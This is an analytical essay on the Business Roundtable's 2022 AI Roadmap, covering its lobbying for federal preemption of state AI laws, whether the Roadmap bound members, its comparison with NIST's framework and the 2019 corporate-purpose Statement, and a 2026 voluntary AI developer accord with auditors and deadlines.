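In its March 2025 advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the Business Roundtable still recommended the gap assessment but now also asked for federal AI legislation "with strong preemption". It counted over 700 AI-related bills in 47 states and said that companies had already had trouble with differing state privacy laws.

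The Business Roundtable went further in a letter to the White House science office, written in October 2025 or later, saying that it "strongly supports broad federal preemption". It wrote that this did not require comprehensive AI legislation, and that a mix of narrower laws, regulations and executive actions would be enough. By then it counted more than 1,100 state bills. The number has grown, but it counts bills introduced, and companies only have to comply with those that pass.

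Much of the letter resembles the 2022 document, including the focus on "bad actors", but it adds some detail about the sandboxes that the earlier document lacked. Companies would apply for waivers from particular rules, agencies would learn from the results, and there would be a plan for returning each company to full compliance.

Two other requests depart from the earlier approach. The Roundtable now favoured transparency requirements, such as published evaluations and safety frameworks, for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. These requirements apply to a technology regardless of its use. They are sensible because a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone knows how customers will use it, but they are hard to reconcile with the same letter's advice to avoid rules "specific to AI models".

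The Roundtable also asked the Federal Reserve to declare that its guidance on managing model risk does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The guidance may well fit these systems badly, but updating it would have been more consistent with the Roundtable's 2022 position that government should apply, extend or update existing rules.

Preemption creates a similar difficulty. In 2022 the Roundtable wanted government to find and fill gaps, but removing a state law before a federal rule replaces it creates one. Illinois, for instance, requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. A broad preemption law could end that requirement, and the applicant in the example would again have no way of knowing about the tool. The Roundtable has a fair point that employers hiring in many states need consistent rules, but a federal disclosure rule would meet that need without leaving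 the applicant worse off.

The White House moved toward the Roundtable's position. In a December 2025 executive order, it called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and told officials to draft recommendations for overriding conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The resulting proposals, released on 20 March 2026, would preempt state laws on developer liability and create no new federal rulemaking agency, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported. The Business Roundtable welcomed them the same day, saying a federal law that avoided "a patchwork of state rules" would give businesses certainty.

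Congress has been harder to persuade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. The largest developers would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the preemption, said it would turn a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling".

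The draft would do little for most of the Roundtable's members, which use AI more than they build it. An employer would still face every state's rules on hiring tools. That may be one reason the Business Roundtable listed no statement on the draft through late August. Preemption was still in dispute in early December, when a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate argued over it on a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

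Companies that use AI now have a second lobby besides the Roundtable, America's AI Deployer Council. Its seven members are General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, FedEx, GE Aerospace, John Deere and United Airlines. According to Mills, the council complains that policymakers have overlooked companies like these. Leaders of at least two of the seven have chaired the Roundtable. Mary Barra of General Motors was chair when it published the Policy Recommendations, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan had been chair a few years earlier.

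## Whether the Roadmap bound member companies

Neither the law nor the Roundtable's own rules bound member companies to the Roadmap. A company can also be held to a standard by its public promises or by fear for its reputation, but the Roadmap did little to get companies to make such promises or to put their reputations at risk.

### Law and membership rules

The Roadmap did not legally bind member companies, because the Roundtable is a lobbying association that cannot make law, and the Roadmap is not a contract between it and its members. A bank could ignore all ten principles without breaking the law, though it still had to obey the lending and discrimination laws that already applied to it.

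The Roadmap could matter indirectly in a lawsuit. American courts often let an injured person cite industry guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If a hospital's diagnostic software harmed a patient, for example, the patient might cite the Roadmap's principle on monitoring to argue that the hospital should have kept checking the software. But such guidance is only evidence, and the hospital could answer that the Roundtable merely offered principles to "consider".

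The Roundtable announced no signatories, reporting duties or deadlines for the Roadmap, and Meyer and Murray noted that it "has no enforcement tools". That was probably a choice, since an association can usually set conditions for membership. The American Chemistry Council, for example, makes its safety programme, Responsible Care, a condition of membership and requires outside audits.

The Business Roundtable used firmer language on its AI page, where it wrote that its chief executives "are committed to building trust in AI", including by adopting Responsible AI governance. It named no company and no action that an outsider could check, although the statement sounds like a promise on behalf of every member.

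In July 2023 the Business Roundtable told the White House that organisations should be free to choose their own measures, consistent with existing consumer law and frameworks such as NIST's. A member could therefore consider the principle on bias, decide that its current checks were enough, and change nothing while still following the Roadmap.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

A company's statements about its AI can bind it under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

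Suppose the software firm in the hiring example advertises that it tests its CV-scoring tool for bias every three months, and an employer buys the tool for that reason. If the firm has not run a test for a year, the advertisement is false. The FTC could act even if no law required the tests.

In December 2024 the FTC brought a similar case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, alleging that it had claimed without adequate evidence that its product was free of gender and racial bias. IntelliVision settled and accepted an order that forbids such claims unless it has tests to support them.

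The Roadmap is not a claim by any member company about its own practices. A customer cannot tell from the Roundtable's advice to guard against unfair bias whether a particular firm does so. A firm that wrote on its website that it follows the Roadmap would be making its own claim, but regulators would struggle to prove it false because the firm need only have considered the principles.

General statements of values are hard to enforce in other areas of law too. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the company's ethics code had misled them because its chief executive had violated it. The court treated the code as aspirational.

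### Ten companies' examples

The main evidence that members took up the principles is *AI Innovation at Work*, the Roundtable's follow-up from January 2023. It covers ten companies, listed in the announcement, Business Roundtable's *New Report* (2023): Accenture, Booz Allen, Dell Technologies, GM, Honeywell, IBM, Johnson Controls, SAP, SAS and Visa. In the follow-up's introduction, the Roundtable called the principles "more than abstract concepts" and wrote that members were already acting on them.

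The Business Roundtable described work at several of these companies in its July 2023 letter to the White House. SAS sells Viya, a platform for checking data, looking for bias, explaining a model's output and monitoring its performance. Booz Allen's aiSSEMBLE builds some of the same functions, including drift detection, into AI development. Visa's Advanced Authorization estimates how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent before it goes through.

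The SAS and Booz Allen examples match the Roadmap closely. A bank that used Viya would have many of the tools it needed to monitor its loan model. But these are products for sale, and a customer can buy a tool for measuring bias and ignore the results.

The Visa example is weaker. A fraud-prevention model can block honest customers' payments, and the letter does not report how often Visa's does so or whether it affects some groups more than others. Visa was already promoting the system in 2019, so the 2022 Roadmap cannot have been the reason for building it.

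The Roundtable chose which ten companies to feature, and they make up less than 5% of its membership of over 200. Accenture's chief executive had led the work on the Roadmap, and Visa's chaired the technology committee. Six of the ten mainly sell computing, software or consulting. None is a bank, an insurer or a retailer, although the Roundtable has many such members and some of them use AI to make decisions about individuals.

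The examples show that some large companies had relevant tools and procedures by 2023, but not how common these were or whether the Roadmap influenced them. A survey of all members would be better evidence if it covered something definite, such as whether each company had a dedicated budget for AI governance before January 2022 and a year later. It would also need to include similar companies outside the Roundtable, because interest in AI was growing everywhere. The Roundtable does not appear to have published such a survey.

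### The NIST framework

In the letter to Senators Hickenlooper and Blackburn, the Business Roundtable (2023) also wrote that its members were "at the forefront" of putting the NIST AI Risk Management Framework into practice, and listed areas where the framework overlaps with the Roundtable's own documents. For example, the framework and the Roundtable's documents all favour weighing an AI system's benefits and harms against those of the alternatives, and building a culture of accountability through teams with varied backgrounds.

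This overlap is plausible, but it could not make the Roadmap binding, because NIST's framework is also voluntary. NIST released the first version on 26 January 2023, exactly a year after the Roadmap, so the Roundtable had not based its principles on the finished framework.

The framework made some of the principles easier to apply by dividing the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. For the bank's loan model, mapping includes recording what the model is for and whom it affects. Measuring includes testing it for accuracy and bias, and managing means deciding what to do about the results. Governing covers the policies and responsibilities for the other three functions.

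NIST also asks organisations to document their evaluation of bias and to have policies for the risks of software from outside suppliers. The Roundtable's 2023 summary of the Roadmap omits both, and Forrester had found the supplier policies missing from the Roadmap itself. A bank that used both NIST's document and the Roadmap would probably get most of its practical instructions from NIST.

Voluntary guidance can gain legal force when a law refers to it. A Texas AI law, in effect since January 2026, gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violations through an internal review, if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. Customers can also write NIST's framework into supplier contracts. The Roadmap would be poorly suited to either use, because few of its principles are specific enough for a judge or customer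 to check whether a company followed them.

### Reputation and the 2019 Statement

Concern for its reputation can lead a company to keep a promise that no court would enforce. The Roadmap did not create that pressure, because outsiders could not tell which companies had promised to follow it or when one had broken its promise. Forrester predicted that the announcement would bring responsible AI to senior executives' attention. It may well have done so, especially for the 61 who worked on the text, but it did not commit them to following the principles.

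The closest precedent is the Roundtable's 2019 Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, which should have had more force than the Roadmap because 181 named chief executives signed it. *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) describes a sharply divided reaction. Some people saw the signatures as evidence that American business was changing, while others called them cheap talk.

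To look for evidence of change, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School first asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the board of directors had not approved it (Bebchuk and Tallarita, *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, 2020). They argued that a chief executive who meant to change a company's purpose would at least have consulted the board. Most companies did not answer, but it is hard to explain such a lopsided result by which ones replied.

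A larger study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022), reviewed the corporate documents of more than 100 US public companies that had joined the Statement. Many had updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020 but generally did not add language that improved the position of employees, customers or other stakeholders. Most of the companies' guidelines still put shareholders first. The great majority of companies did not mention the Statement in the proxy statements they later sent to shareholders.

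Shareholders submitted over 40 proposals asking companies to put the Statement into effect. Most of the companies replied that signing it did not require the proposed changes, and none accepted that it required any. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the Statement was mostly public relations.

Defenders of stakeholder governance had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. In March 2020, in a post listed by Columbia Law School, Martin Lipton and four colleagues at the law firm Wachtell Lipton accused Bebchuk of attacking "the committed positions of influential institutions", including the Roundtable. The later study, however, cast doubt on whether such positions were committed.

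A better reply is that the signatories already treated their stakeholders well and were describing what they did. This may be true of some companies, and it would explain why they saw no need for changes, but then the Statement did not bind them to anything new. Governance documents are also an imperfect measure of conduct, since a company can raise wages or improve safety without rewriting its guidelines. The study is strong evidence that companies did not accept new obligations, and weaker evidence about how they treated people.

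Unlike the Statement, the Roadmap had no signatories, so a shareholder who wanted to hold a company to it would have had even less to cite. But it deals with narrower matters, such as monitoring and security, that a company has its own reasons to take seriously. A bank, for example, loses money if its loan model stops working, so it may follow much of the Roadmap without feeling bound by it.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) suggested that one motive for stakeholder rhetoric might be to relieve pressure for regulation. Kahn suspected a similar motive behind the Roundtable's AI documents, but this is no easier to prove.

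Concern for reputation can also push companies away from such commitments. The State Financial Officers Foundation, a group of mostly Republican state treasurers and other officials, attacked the Statement in a 2024 letter to the Roundtable. It complained that chief executives had "assumed that they knew better" when they moved the focus of corporations away from shareholders (SFOF 2024). By then, a company that advertised its duties to stakeholders risked criticism from officials who help manage public money.

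### The standards AI companies signed in 2026

The voluntary accord that six AI developers signed in September 2026 is a more definite commitment than the Roadmap. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that President Trump also signed the accord and compared it to a constitution. The accord calls for independent auditors to assess whether the companies' AI systems work as intended.

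The accord is still not law. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles" with voluntary commitments, while Trump called it "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the FTC, the agency most likely to police companies' claims about their products. But *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) noted that the text leaves open the possibility of putting its measures into law later.

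The original text had no dates, but the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form a safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

| | 2019 Statement | 2022 Roadmap | 2026 accord |
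|---|---|---|---|
| Named signatories | 181 chief executives | None | Six AI companies and the president |
| Deadlines | None | None | December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Outside checks | None | None | External auditors |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

These dates make some of the promises easy to check, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by 1 January 2027. If a company falsely tells customers that it has, the law on deceptive claims could apply. Other parts are less firm. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Stan also pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

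### The Roadmap's status in 2025 and 2026

The Business Roundtable's AI page still presented the Roadmap's ten principles in February 2025. In August 2026, its website still carried the launch announcement, which listed "innovate with and for diversity" first. The announcement's continued presence is weak evidence that the association still promotes the Roadmap, because leaving an old press release online requires no decision.

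The diversity principle has come under the most political pressure. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, one of the areas where the Roundtable had claimed an overlap. Sweet, the Accenture chief executive who had led the drafting of the Roadmap, told her staff in February 2025 that the company was ending its global diversity goals. This did not contradict the Roadmap, which sets no such goals, but it shows how little the principle constrained even her company.

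The Roundtable does not appear to have withdrawn the diversity principle, or to have publicly defended it since the change of administration. It does not seem to have revised the other nine principles either, although it described the work as "a continually evolving journey".
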